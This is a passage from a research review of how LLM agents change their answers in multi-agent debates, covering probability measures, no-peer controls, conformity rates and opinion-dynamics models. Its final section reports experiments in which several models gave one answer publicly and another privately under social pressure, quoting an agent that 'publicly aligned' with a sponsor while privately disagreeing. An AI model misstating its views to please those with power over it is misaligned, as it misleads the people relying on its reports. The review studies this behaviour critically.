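A model's view can also change less than its switch to a different option suggests. Qian gives a randomly chosen example from a question that asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Terra had picked "not a moral issue", arguing that an orientation harms nobody and that the same standards apply to all relationships. Inkling replied that people usually understand the question as asking about relationships and social acceptance, so "morally acceptable" was the clearer answer. Terra strongly agreed and switched. It rejected moral condemnation both before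 and after the switch, and mainly changed how it read the survey question.

### The effect of having answered

An argument might weaken an agent's support for an option without making it switch. To look for such changes, Qian read token probabilities from the two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, in the two-agent mixed-family debates. Before a sampled turn, the program sent the model the discussion it was about to answer and asked for a single option letter, with reasoning turned off. The program then divided each letter's probability by the total for all the option letters. If "A" had a probability of 0.45, "B" had 0.05 and other tokens shared the rest, the program would record 90% for "A".

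Suppose the agent chose option *c* at its previous turn, t′. Qian's first measure, D1, is the change in that option's probability between the reading before turn t′ and the reading before the current turn, *t*:

Δp = p_t(c) − p_t′(c)

The average probability rose from 92.1% to 95.5% for Qwen and from 96.3% to 96.9% for Inkling. After messages that disagreed with the agent, the average change was +3.0 points for Qwen and −1.3 for Inkling, so objections had little effect on probabilities that were already near their maximum.

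These averages leave out each agent's first turn, where the change was much larger. Qwen's average probability for the option it went on to choose was 45.9% when the input contained only the question and 93.0% once it included the initial answers. Inkling's rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes the increase to the agent having stated an answer. That probably explains most of the increase, but the second input also contained the other agent's initial answer, which often supported the same option.

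Experiments that control the model's earlier answer more tightly support Qian's explanation. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 open-weight models on pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. The experimenter wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the model's own first turn, then measured the log-odds of its answer to the second question:

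ℓ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

The two conversations differed by only one token, so any difference in ℓ must come from that token. The earlier answer shifted the later one in the same or the opposite direction, depending on the questions. The model hadn't chosen the first answer, so the answer's presence in the conversation was enough to have an effect.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how seeing its first answer affects a model's second answer to the same question. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice that supposedly came from another model, and answered again. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the experimenters replaced its first answer with "xx", but in only 13.1% when the first answer was visible. It never changed its answer when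 the first answer was visible and the advice contained no information.

The same effect appears in debates about policy. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave groups of six agents the profiles of Korean citizens and had them discuss a choice between two policies for three rounds. A private survey after each round recorded which policy each agent preferred, and the program never copied these answers into the discussion. When nothing in the discussion stated an agent's starting position, about half the agents running on GPT-6 Sol changed sides. Adding one line to the first-round prompt to remind the agent of its position brought this share close to zero.

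In a further test, the agents opened by arguing for an assigned side, and none switched sides. When Jang and colleagues hid an agent's own messages from the private survey, 47% switched. Hiding the messages of another agent on the same side made no difference. In a separate debate about nuclear reactors, the researchers showed agents an argument against their current position and varied its supposed source. When they labeled the argument as coming from the agent's own previous turn, between 81% and 93% switched, depending on the model.

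These results suggest that Qian's agents may have been stable partly because they could read their own initial answers on every turn, much like the agents whose starting position Jang and colleagues restated. The two studies also used different models, questions and group sizes, so the visible answers may not explain all of the difference. An agent that gives the same option four times may be repeating what it can see in the conversation, and may assign that option a high probability for the same reason. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent would choose the option again should remove its earlier answers before asking.

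### Arguments and filler

Another weakness of D1 is that the conversation grows between the two readings. The later input contains both the agent's own latest reply and the other agent's response, so a change in probability could come from either. Qian's second measure, D2, varies only the latest message. The model reads the debate so far, ending with either the other agent's actual argument or *filler*. The filler is a dull sentence about a moderator noting the time, repeated until it is about as long as the argument. The model then rates how far it agrees with its own earlier position text, using letters from A ("completely disagree") to G ("completely agree").

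With the letters numbered from 1 to 7, the expected rating is

μ = Σ k · p(k)

and the effect of the argument is

Δ = μ(argument) − μ(filler)

For example, if the model gives G a probability of 0.8 and F 0.2, μ is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8. A negative Δ means the agent endorsed its earlier text less after the argument than after the filler.

When the other agent had strongly agreed with it, Qwen's ratings were almost the same in both conditions (6.86 and 6.84). When the two agents kept disagreeing, its rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Its most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 comparisons that followed an objection, but in only 1 of 87 that followed strong agreement. Inkling hardly responded to objections, and its most likely rating stayed at "completely agree" in 44 of 52 comparisons.

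Objections therefore affected Qwen in a way that a record of the options it chose would not show. D2 concerns the whole text, including the reasons, so an agent can keep the same answer but lower its rating because it has accepted criticism of one reason.

The filler differs from a no-peer control because the model still reads the other agent's earlier messages. The argument differs from the filler, a sentence about a moderator, in both reasoning and disagreement, so the drop might come from the objection alone. Comparing the argument with a bare "I disagree", or with a bad argument of the same length, would help to separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the disagreement.

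### Instructed opposition

The main study left the amount of disagreement up to the agents, and they seldom disagreed much. Qian therefore ran a second test with the two-agent mixed-family committees. At selected points in the existing debates, Qian privately instructed one agent to reject the central conclusion of the message it was answering and to give concrete reasons. The other agent, which was not shown the instruction, then replied, and the debate ended there. Qian compared 300 such cases with the same points in the original debates.

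With the instruction, the challenging agents disagreed in every case, whereas they had strongly agreed in 52.3% of the original cases. Among the agents that answered them, the share labeled as strongly agreeing fell from 50.0% to 6.3%, and the share labeled "leaning disagree" rose from 25.7% to 76.0%. Yet these agents switched options in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the original debates.

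These labels changed so much because the challenger's position had changed. An agent that favours free buses should agree with a message for abolishing fares and disagree with a message against it. If the challenger reverses its position, an agent with a constant stance has to reverse its agreement label, so a swing from agreement to disagreement can be a sign of stability.

Qwen's endorsement of its earlier text changed more than its options did. It was 6.76 after filler, 6.26 after the original messages, and 5.54 after the instructed opposition. Inkling's endorsement fell only from 6.99 to 6.79.

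Qian infers that forcing agents to disagree rarely changes their positions, and recommends giving them different information or tools instead. The results fit that advice but don't test it. The challengers also had to argue against whatever conclusion they found, including sound ones. On the question about university education, the instruction would have required an agent to argue that it matters more for boys. An agent that kept its answer after that argument may have been right to reject it, so the low rate of switching isn't evidence that agents ignore good arguments.

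### Probabilities of a next answer

Qian treats figures like the 93.0% for Qwen's chosen option as probabilities of the model's next answer in a particular context, not as measurements of a belief. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a guessing game to explain why the difference matters. A user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then later asks for the number.

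Suppose the program always picks the most likely token until the user asks for the number, and then samples the answer at random. The model may answer 7 in one run and 3 in another. Its state was identical in both runs until the answer was sampled, so it can't have held a different secret number in each. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating a later report as evidence that the model had already made the choice. The mistake is also possible without random sampling, because the user's final question changes the model's input.

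Qian's readings also come from a new question, asked with the tone instruction removed, reasoning turned off and only a single letter requested. The probabilities describe the model's response to that altered input. The agent might choose a different option in the debate itself, where it reasons and writes a reply first. *My Answer is C* (2024) found a related mismatch in earlier instruction-tuned models, whose first-token probabilities on survey questions did not match the answers they wrote out. Qian avoided part of that problem by asking for only a letter, which makes the first token the whole answer. Reading activations does not necessarily solve the problem either, since *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) reports that an internal measure of agreement did not reliably track stated agreement in individual conversations.

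Qian's figures may contain an example of such a mismatch. In 11 comparisons, Qwen or Inkling had just read an objection that it was about to agree with strongly. With reasoning off, Qwen gave its old option an average probability of 90.9%, and Inkling gave its old option 92.1%. Yet mixed-family agents in this situation switched options 55.0% of the time. That rate includes Terra, whose probabilities Qian couldn't read, and there are too few cases to be sure of a mismatch. But they suggest that a probability above 90% may poorly predict what an agent will choose once it has reasoned about the objection.

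## Why did the agent change its answer?

When an agent changes its answer after an objection, the objection may not be the cause. In the bus-fare debate, A stops supporting free transport in turn 4, after B objects to the cost, but A might have done the same if the program had only prompted it to think again. To find the cause, an experimenter has to know what the same agent would have answered from the same starting point after reading something else, which a transcript doesn't show.

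### One first answer, three second rounds

Hao, Wu and colleagues, in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, made the comparison with groups of five copies of GPT-4o. Working alone, each copy first answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with subjects from biology to law. Even at temperature 0, the five copies disagreed on 1,040 questions. Only those went on to a second round, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs.

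The program ran the second round three times for every pair, always starting from the same first answer:

- *Self-reflection* is the no-peer control. The prompt repeats the question and the agent's own earlier answer.
- *Stance-only* adds the answers of the other four agents.
- *Full reasoning* adds their answers and the reasoning behind them.

All three prompts end with a request for the agent to reconsider the question based on the information above. None of them refers to a majority or to the other agents' reliability.

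The three outcomes determine each pair's category. A pair shows *reconsideration instability* if the agent changes its answer under self-reflection. It shows *strict conformity* if the agent keeps its answer under self-reflection but switches to a peer's answer in the stance-only condition. It shows *reasoning-only adoption* if the agent keeps its answer in both of those conditions and switches to a peer's answer only after reading the peers' reasoning.

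| Category | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration instability | 1,923 | 36.98% |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 18.5% |
| Reasoning-only adoption | 487 | 9.4% |
| Stable | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Other | 143 | 2.8% |

Hao and colleagues calculate the rate of strict conformity only among the 3,277 pairs that were stable without peers, which makes it 29.30%.

In the stance-only debates, agents adopted a peer's answer in 2,141 cases. In 1,181 of these (55%), the agent also changed its answer when it saw no peer. The peer may still have influenced these agents, but the switch alone is poor evidence of that.

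### How much the control depends on its design

The 36.98% figure comes from questions on which copies of the model had already disagreed, so it would be lower for questions in general. The figure also depends on how the request is worded. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o each of its earlier answers to the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider". A request to reconsider may suggest that something was wrong with the first answer.

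Showing the model its earlier answer also affects how often it changes that answer. Kumaran and colleagues used a baseline in which the model saw neither its first answer nor any advice, so a change could come only from random sampling or small differences between the prompts. As the previous section described, Gemma never changed its answer when it could see that answer and got no new information. The rate at which a model changes its answer without outside input therefore depends on what the prompt includes, so a no-peer control has to match the debate in everything except the peers, as the three prompts here do.

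Models also differ widely. The table compares GPT-4o with two other models on MMLU-Pro. Its last three columns split the cases of strict conformity by whether the answers before and after the change were correct.

| Model | Pairs | Changed without peers | Strict conformity among stable pairs | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 705 | 11.91% | 21.9% | 39 | 40 | 57 |
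| GPT-4o | 5,200 | 36.98% | 29.3% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Qwen3-Plus | 1,685 | 74.07% | 38.7% | 37 | 39 | 93 |

Each model was tested on the questions its own copies disagreed on, so the rows cover different questions. But the baselines differ too much to use one model's baseline for another.

Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07% of its answers when it reconsidered alone and only 47.83% when it saw the other agents' answers. Subtracting the first rate from the second would put peer influence at minus 26 points, but seeing the other answers apparently led some agents to keep their own and others to change theirs. An evaluator can separate these two effects by comparing the conditions pair by pair.

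Because the pairwise method relies on a single self-reflection call, it can mistake random answer changes for conformity. Suppose an agent changes its answer 30% of the time whatever it reads, and always to an answer that some peer holds. It will pass the stability check 70% of the time, and in 30% of those cases it will then change in the stance-only condition. The measured strict-conformity rate would be 30%, very close to the rate measured for GPT-4o, even though no peer influenced the agent. The method can also undercount conformity, because an agent that changes by chance under self-reflection can't be counted as conforming afterwards. A second self-reflection call would show how many of the "stable" pairs change without peer input.

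Other tests make it unlikely that chance explains most of the result. In one, Hao and colleagues chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed prone to adopting a wrong answer, and told it that its earlier answer was correct. It picked a particular wrong answer in 8.2% of cases when it saw no peer, and in 63.6% when the prompt presented that answer as a peer's. These rates are far higher than in an ordinary debate because of how the cases were selected. In 247 cases, GPT-4o had not actually given the correct answer earlier, and in 193 of those it had originally chosen the same wrong answer. The gap between the two rates is still strong evidence that a peer's bare answer can cause a switch.

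### Good changes and bad ones

Of the 960 GPT-4o pairs that showed strict conformity, 349 changed from wrong to correct, 295 from correct to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. An earlier version of the paper described conformity as mostly harmful and reported that 63.6% of these changes went from correct to wrong, but that figure also included the wrong-to-wrong changes ((295 + 316) / 960). The latest version separates the two groups and drops the claim.

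An agent can only copy a correct answer if a peer has one. Of the 1,811 pairs that were wrong and stable without peers, 49.2% had no correct peer, and only 11.3% faced a correct majority. Agents were also much less likely to switch when peers shared their answer. Agents with a correct answer gave it up for a peer's 68.4% of the time when no peer agreed with them, compared with 6.3% when three of the four did.

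The 487 cases of reasoning-only adoption don't show that reasoning produces better changes than bare answers. In 146 of them the agent moved from wrong to correct, in 166 from correct to wrong, and in 175 from one wrong answer to another. These agents hadn't changed their answers when shown only a bare answer, so they aren't a representative sample of all the agents that read the reasoning.

A further experiment varied what a single peer wrote in support of a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the answer in 64.4% of the selected cases when the peer only stated it, and in 64.8% when the peer also asserted that it was correct. The rate rose to 78.2% when the peer added generic text that looked like reasoning but didn't address the question, and to 87.0% with a plausible false argument. But replacing the bare assertion with generic text lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate from 23.8% to 11.8%. The false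 arguments were the most persuasive messages for all three models, but they were also the longest, so length may explain part of their effect.

Reading the peers' reasoning did not make the group's majority vote more accurate than self-reflection did. Over all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, slightly above the 76.2% from the first answers, though full reasoning used 57% more tokens than self-reflection. Individual agents did benefit on the disputed questions, improving from 36.9% correct at first to 42.2% after self-reflection and 45.9% after full reasoning.

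These results all come from questions with an answer key and a single round of contact with peers. An experimenter could run the same three conditions on the bus-fare question to learn whether B's arguments changed A's answer, but not whether A was right to change it. A long debate is harder to control because, by turn 4, A's own messages already respond to B's. Deleting B's messages would still leave A's replies to them in the transcript.

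### Opinions as weighted averages

The three conditions give the cause of a change a name, but they don't describe how strongly each influence pulls. Researchers who study opinion in human groups have formulas for that. In the simplest, the DeGroot model, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, and in a well-connected group everybody ends up agreeing. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a permanent pull towards the opinion each person started with. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) writes it as

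x_i(k+1) = λ_i Σ_j w_ij x_j(k) + (1 − λ_i) x_i(0)

Here x_i(k) is person *i*'s opinion after *k* rounds, the weights w_ij add up to one, and λ_i is the person's *susceptibility* to influence. A susceptibility of 0 means the person never changes their opinion, and a susceptibility of 1 gives the DeGroot model.

Let 1 stand for abolishing fares and 0 for keeping them. A starts at 1 and has a susceptibility of 0.6, all of its social weight goes to its peers, and the peers stay fixed at 0. After one round, A's opinion is

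0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

and it stays at 0.4 in every later round. An evaluator who puts the dividing line at 0.5 will label A as opposed to abolition from then on. Yet the model still contains a constant pull of 0.4 towards abolition. If the peers leave and A gives their weight to its own current opinion, it moves to 0.64, then 0.78, and eventually back to 1.

A DeGroot agent with a weight of 0.6 on its peers and 0.4 on its own current opinion would also be at 0.4 after the first round. It would then move to 0.16 and 0.064, and stay near 0 after the peers left. The two agents would get the same label in every round of the debate and have the same flip count of 1. Only the size of the later movements, or a question asked without the peers, would show which agent was still being pulled back toward its original opinion.

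The model reduces an opinion to a number, keeps the weights constant, and leaves out the content of what anyone says, so a decisive argument and a bare "no" have the same effect if both come from a peer whose opinion is 0. Despite these strong assumptions, experiments have validated the model in small and medium-sized groups of people, according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017).

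Results for language models conflict. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that agents' opinions largely followed the Friedkin–Johnsen model, except those of Mistral Large. Estimated susceptibilities averaged more than 80%, which leaves little weight for the initial opinion.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found that agents gave almost no weight to their initial opinions. They put 30 agents in a network, assigned them opinions on climate change, vaccines or gun control, and fitted eight formulas to the opinions in their posts. Adding a pull towards the initial opinion hardly improved on the DeGroot model, and in the fullest formula its weight never exceeded 0.04. Adding a pull towards a single opinion, the same for all agents whatever they had started with, cut the error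 in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%.

In the gun-control discussions between copies of Llama 3.1, the fitted weight was 0.289 on this shared opinion and 0.004 on the neighbours. By this estimate, the agents would have reached much the same opinions even if they had barely read each other's posts, although a reader could easily have mistaken the change for persuasion.

### An anchor estimated from the debate

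In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, no opinion can rise above the highest starting opinion or fall below the lowest, because every step is an average of opinions within that range. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, observed debates that broke this rule. Three agents, all copies of one model, diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and stated probabilities for their five most likely candidates. In each of five further rounds, every agent read its own previous answer and one neighbour's. In one example with Llama 3.1 70B, the stated probability of the correct disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above any agent's starting value.

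Their explanation is that each agent has a hidden *anchor*, b_i, which can differ from its first answer. With one neighbour *j*, the rule is

x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) − α(x_i(k) − x_j(k)) − β_i(x_i(k) − b_i)

where α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and β_i the strength of the anchor's. Setting α = 0.6, β = 0.4, b = 1 and the neighbour at 0 gives the bus-fare result of 0.4 again. The difference appears when the anchor lies outside the starting range. If all three agents start at 0.6 with anchors at 0.95, they climb towards 0.95 together, whereas in the Friedkin–Johnsen model they would stay at 0.6. This is less of a break with the older theory than it seems, since the 2017 tutorial also lets the anchor and the initial opinion be different numbers.

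To estimate the anchor b_i, Pokharel and Dantu look at how far each opinion moved in each round. They replace the product β_i b_i with a single unknown, γ_i, which makes the equation linear, and find the values that best fit all the movements. They then divide γ_i by β_i to get b_i. When β_i is close to zero, this division turns small errors into large ones.

A formula with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits better, so they also tested whether the estimates could predict a new debate. They ran every case three times, fitted the formula to two runs and used it to predict the third. The table gives the average R² for the changes from round to round. A perfect prediction scores 1, predicting the average change every time scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

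| Model | Hidden anchor, same runs | Hidden anchor, new run | Friedkin–Johnsen, new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | −0.94 | 0.12 |

The anchor improves predictions for Llama. It adds nothing on average for Qwen and makes predictions much worse for gpt-oss, although it looked convincing for both models in the runs used for fitting. Even for Llama, individual anchors are uncertain. The confidence interval for the strength of an agent's anchor in a single run included zero in 46% of cases.

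Pokharel and Dantu call the anchor the agent's "internal belief", but they say they inferred it rather than measured it, and that they haven't linked it to anything inside the model. Confidence can also leave the starting range for simpler reasons. If two people each think an answer is 60% likely and have independent evidence, combining their odds gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69%, without any hidden belief. Copies of one model reading the same symptoms don't have independent evidence, but they may react to agreement as if they did. Stated confidence can also rise from round to round for no good reason, as it did in Prasad and Nguyen's debates.

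### A written record of the evidence

Instead of estimating what moved an agent, a researcher can build one whose stance moves only by a known rule. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, keep the stance in a separate program. One model extracts the arguments from each message and labels them as for or against the proposition. A classifier or a language model rates their strength from 0 to 1. If two arguments on the same side are nearly identical, only the stronger one counts. The program then adds up the arguments in log-odds:

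L = Σ p_i ln(1 + s_i γ_i)

S = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

For each argument, p_i is +1 or −1 depending on its side, and s_i is its strength. The factor γ_i is the *anchoring* setting *a* for arguments the agent started with and the *uptake* setting *u* for those that came up later. The stance S runs from −1 (full opposition) to +1 (full support), and the language model receives it as an instruction for its next message.

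Suppose A starts with one argument for free buses, of strength 0.8, and B then makes two distinct arguments against, of strengths 0.9 and 0.7. With *a* = 1 and *u* = 0.5,

L = ln 1.8 − ln 1.45 − ln 1.35 = −0.08

and the stance is −0.04, so A now leans very slightly towards keeping fares. With *u* = 0.3, the same arguments leave A at +0.08. The record shows which arguments moved A and by how much. Repetition has no effect if the program recognises it, and in one test the stance stayed the same after three or five repeats of an argument. A compliment such as "You make an excellent point about funding" should have no effect either, provided that the extractor finds no argument in it.

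The rule assumes that arguments can be separated, scored and added up. Separating them worked well on 100 simple test arguments. The extractor found a claim in 97 and got the side right in 94. Scoring them was harder. The classifier's scores correlated with human ratings of argument quality at 0.72, but the language model's correlated at only 0.09. Even an accurate quality score would have a limitation, because a well-made argument isn't necessarily one that should change somebody's mind.

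Yang and colleagues say that the agents' stance changes largely reflect a rule the researchers chose, so the engine can't be used to explain why an ordinary language model changed its answer. They compared the rule with data from 2,495 people who privately gave their opinions before and after online discussions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rule's typical error in reconstructing the final opinion was 0.466, only slightly better than the 0.489 from assuming that nobody changed.

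In the same data, the final stance alone often couldn't distinguish a firmly anchored agent from an open-minded one. For 958 of 2,441 participants, the researchers found two different settings of anchoring and uptake that would reach the same final stance from the same evidence. In 869 of those cases, the two paths were at least 0.20 apart at some point.

### Whether a fitted anchor is anything more

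Researchers can check an estimation method by using it on agents whose true settings they know. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) did this for stubbornness in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Like the Belief Engine, their program stores each agent's stance outside the language model, here as a probability. One model puts the stance into words, another converts the message back into a number, and the listener's stance moves part of the way towards that number, with stubborn agents moving less. The researchers set seven levels of stubbornness, ran the discussions and estimated the levels from how far the agents' stances moved. For all four language models tested, the estimates were in the right order but somewhat too low, with a true value of 32 estimated at 25 to 30.

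So stubbornness can still be detected after beliefs are converted into language and back. But the calculation uses the speaker's and the listener's stored probabilities, which an evaluator of an ordinary debate doesn't have. These agents were also given a stubbornness setting, so there was one to find.

In the same experiment, when Akbar and colleagues made all the agents easy to persuade, the group should have settled near its average starting opinion of 0.50. It did with GPT-5.4, but ended at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The models had distorted the stances slightly in one direction when writing or reading the messages, and the errors accumulated. Fitting a shared opinion or a hidden anchor to the Llama discussions would probably have shown a strong pull towards 0, although the program gave no agent a belief near 0.

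Probine and colleagues call the shared opinion they estimate an "effective modeling component" and say it may combine the model's leanings with effects of the prompt, training and the method for measuring stance. They also reminded their agents of their assigned positions throughout. Pokharel and Dantu's anchors for Llama have passed a harder test because they predict new runs, but those runs used the same cases and prompts, so an effect of the prompt would carry over just as well as a belief.

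The location of Llama's anchors is also evidence that they aren't beliefs. In 92% of runs they lay more than 0.10 outside the range of the agents' first answers, which the agents had given alone. If an anchor were what the agent thought regardless of its neighbours, those first answers should have been close to it. The pull toward the anchor may come from being asked again, or from rereading a confident answer. A no-peer control, which removes the neighbour's answer from the prompt, could test this. The formula predicts that each agent will then move all the way to its anchor. If it does, the anchor describes how the model reconsiders its own answers. If it doesn't, the estimate depends on the neighbours, whose influence it was supposed to exclude.

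## Do agents answer differently when the other side cannot see?

A no-peer control removes the peer's message. An experimenter can also keep the message and hide only the reply from the peer. Suppose agent A concedes to agent B on bus fares but still answers "abolish" when told that B won't see the answer. Agent A read B's argument in both cases, so the argument alone can't explain the concession.

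### Two answers from one history

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues compared, at every turn, the answers agents gave when the other side could see them and when it could not. In each debate, two copies of a model discuss a decision for five rounds, and one agent depends on the other's goodwill. In one scenario, an early-career researcher sees the value of publishing quickly, but a senior coauthor wants more experiments first. In another, a mid-level manager doubts a candidate for promotion, but a senior leader sponsors the candidate. In a third, the policy director of an environmental group doubts a climate bill, but the chair of the group's coalition supports it.

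At each turn, the program prompts the agent to complete a survey and write a free reply off the record, then to do both again in public. Both free replies start with a fixed label, such as "PROMOTE" or "DO NOT PROMOTE". Only the public reply enters the history, so the agent never reads its earlier private answers and responds afresh each time to what the two agents have said in public.

The experimenters ran every scenario in five versions. One had no added context, and two added a past event or a future prospect that strengthened the junior agent's own leaning. The other two gave the junior agent something to lose by disagreeing or to gain by agreeing. In the manuscript scenario, for example, the senior coauthor had publicly praised the junior one's rigour, or would soon lead the committee deciding on the junior one's tenure. With ten models and five repeats, this made 750 debates.

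The junior agent's public and private labels differed in 2.8% of turns without added context, 0.5% when the context strengthened its leaning, and 39.9% when the context favoured agreement. The senior agent's labels differed in less than 3% of turns in every version. All five versions included the same confidential channel, and four added social detail, so neither the channel nor the added detail explains the rise to 39.9% by itself.

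The reported standard error for the 39.9% is 1.3 points, which is what 1,500 independent turns would give. But the turns came from only 300 debates, and a split between the two answers often lasted for several turns. Even if all five turns of each debate matched, the standard error would be 2.8 points, which is still far too small to put the increase in doubt.

Models varied very widely around the average. When the context described a past favour, the labels differed in 9.3% of turns for Claude Opus 4.6 and in 92.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

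### Which of the two answers gave way

A difference between the public and private labels doesn't show which one changed. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also report how often the junior agent's public and private answers each matched the senior agent's public stance. Without added context, the average match rate over the ten models is below 3% for both. Under pressure to agree, the rate is about 49% for public answers and 18% for private ones, so the pressure affected private answers too, though much less.

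The table shows some of the more revealing cases.

| Model | Pressure from | Agrees in public | Agrees in private | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | past favour | 98.7% | 6.7% | 92.0% |
| Grok 4 | past favour | 73.3% | 12.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | future dependence | 100.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | future dependence | 10.7% | 26.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | future dependence | 36.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% |
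| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | future dependence | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro fits the simplest account, in which an agent goes along with its superior in public and disagrees in private. The pressure also affected Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but its public and private answers gave way in the same third of the turns, so the difference between them in the last row is zero. Claude Opus 4.6 was also less steady than the difference suggests, because its private agreement rose from 1.3% without added context to 26.7% with it. An evaluator who ranked models only by the difference between their answers would miss these changes.

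Grok's public and private rates of agreement with the senior agent add up to exactly the rate at which its two answers differed, so both answers never agreed with the senior agent in the same turn. In 12% of turns, therefore, Grok opposed the senior agent in public and sided with it in private. In one promotion debate, it stressed formal criteria publicly but supported the candidate privately, out of gratitude for the senior leader's help with its own career.

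DeepSeek yielded more often in private than in public when the junior agent would later depend on the senior one. In one private reply about the manuscript, it gave delay as its "actual view" and cited the senior coauthor's influence on tenure decisions. Studies of people usually count a private shift toward the group's view as acceptance, but here DeepSeek's stated reason for shifting was still the coauthor's power.

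### A promotion supported only in public

In one debate on the promotion committee, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played a manager who owed its own promotion to the senior leader now sponsoring the candidate. In turn 1, it answered "DO NOT PROMOTE" both in public and in private. In turn 2, it changed its public answer to "PROMOTE", praising the leadership's support of emerging talent, and kept that answer to the end. All five of its private answers were "DO NOT PROMOTE".

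By turn 5, the agent explained in its private reply why its public and private answers differed. It wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum" and to honour its sponsor's influence, but that the evidence of sustained, independent work was still insufficient. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues call this pattern *latent objective emergence*, meaning that the agent's written reasoning comes to include a social aim that no prompt stated.

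Someone with only the public transcript would see the agent read the sponsor's case, change its answer once and hold the new stance for four turns, just as if it had been persuaded. The private replies make persuasion a poor explanation, but they don't establish the motive. The agent wrote its explanation after reading its own public "PROMOTE" in the history, and a model can write a plausible reason for a past message even if that reason didn't produce it.

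Private answers can change more often than public ones. In a debate about the manuscript, GPT-OSS-120B's private answer changed three times and its public answer twice. Both went from delaying to submitting and back, and they diverged only in turn 5, when the private answer returned to submitting.

The surveys show a smaller effect than the labels. The junior agent's public and private ratings fell on opposite sides of neutral for 2.6% of items without added context and 6.6% under pressure to agree. Some items, such as whether the other participant was arguing in good faith, had little to do with the decision, which probably explains part of the gap between the surveys and the labels. Even without added pressure, the ratings differed by at least one point on 35.8% of items, so a small difference between one public and one private rating means very little.

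### Questioning a discarded copy

An off-the-record reply that never enters the history is one form of *forked re-asking*. The program copies everything the agent has read so far, adds a question to the copy, records the answer and deletes the copy. The debate then continues from the original. If the question and answer stayed in the history, the agent would read its own answer on every later turn, and the experiments by Armstrong and by Jang and colleagues suggest that this could change what it says next.

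Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, fork the conversation after every turn. One model tries to persuade another, the *persuadee*, whose prompt contains a hidden profile describing how it resists. The persuadee first writes its visible reply. The program then puts three yes-or-no questions to separate copies of the persuadee: whether the persuader has understood its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it is now more open to the proposal than before. Each copy produces a single token, and the program reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

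s_k = p_k(yes) − p_k(no)

B = (1/K) Σ_k s_k

Here *k* is the question and K = 3 is the number of questions. B, which the study calls the belief state, runs from −1 to +1. If a copy of A was asked whether it was more open to keeping fares and gave "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.7, s for that question would be 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5.

B averaged −0.96 at the start of the conversations. Within two or three turns, its values in conversations that ended in full or conditional acceptance diverged from those in the rest. The total change in B also predicted the outcome well. A randomly chosen conversation that ended in full acceptance had an 88% chance of showing a larger rise in B than a randomly chosen one that didn't.

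A high B does not mean the persuadee has decided to accept. In one conversation, B reached +1.0 by turn 6, but the persuadee kept promising to review the plan and had not accepted by turn 10. Liu and colleagues also compared seven trained versions of the persuader. Among conversations that ended with B above 0.5, the share with full acceptance ranged from 22% to 70% across versions.

The choice of questions probably contributes to this gap, since none of them asks whether the persuadee supports the proposal. "Yes" also favours the persuader on every question, so a model that became more willing to say "yes" to anything as a conversation grew friendlier would appear to be changing its mind. Adding a question where "no" favours the persuader would help to detect this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the questions record only a simulated persuadee's self-report.

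For the bus-fare debate, an evaluator could ask the copy the original question. One copy wouldn't be enough, because a public and a private answer can differ by chance. If the agent answers "abolish" 60% of the time, as assumed earlier, the two answers would differ by chance 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), more than the average difference under pressure in the dual-channel study. Twenty public and twenty private copies, all taken from the same point in the debate, would show whether the agent answers "abolish" more often in private.

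### Private interviews before and after

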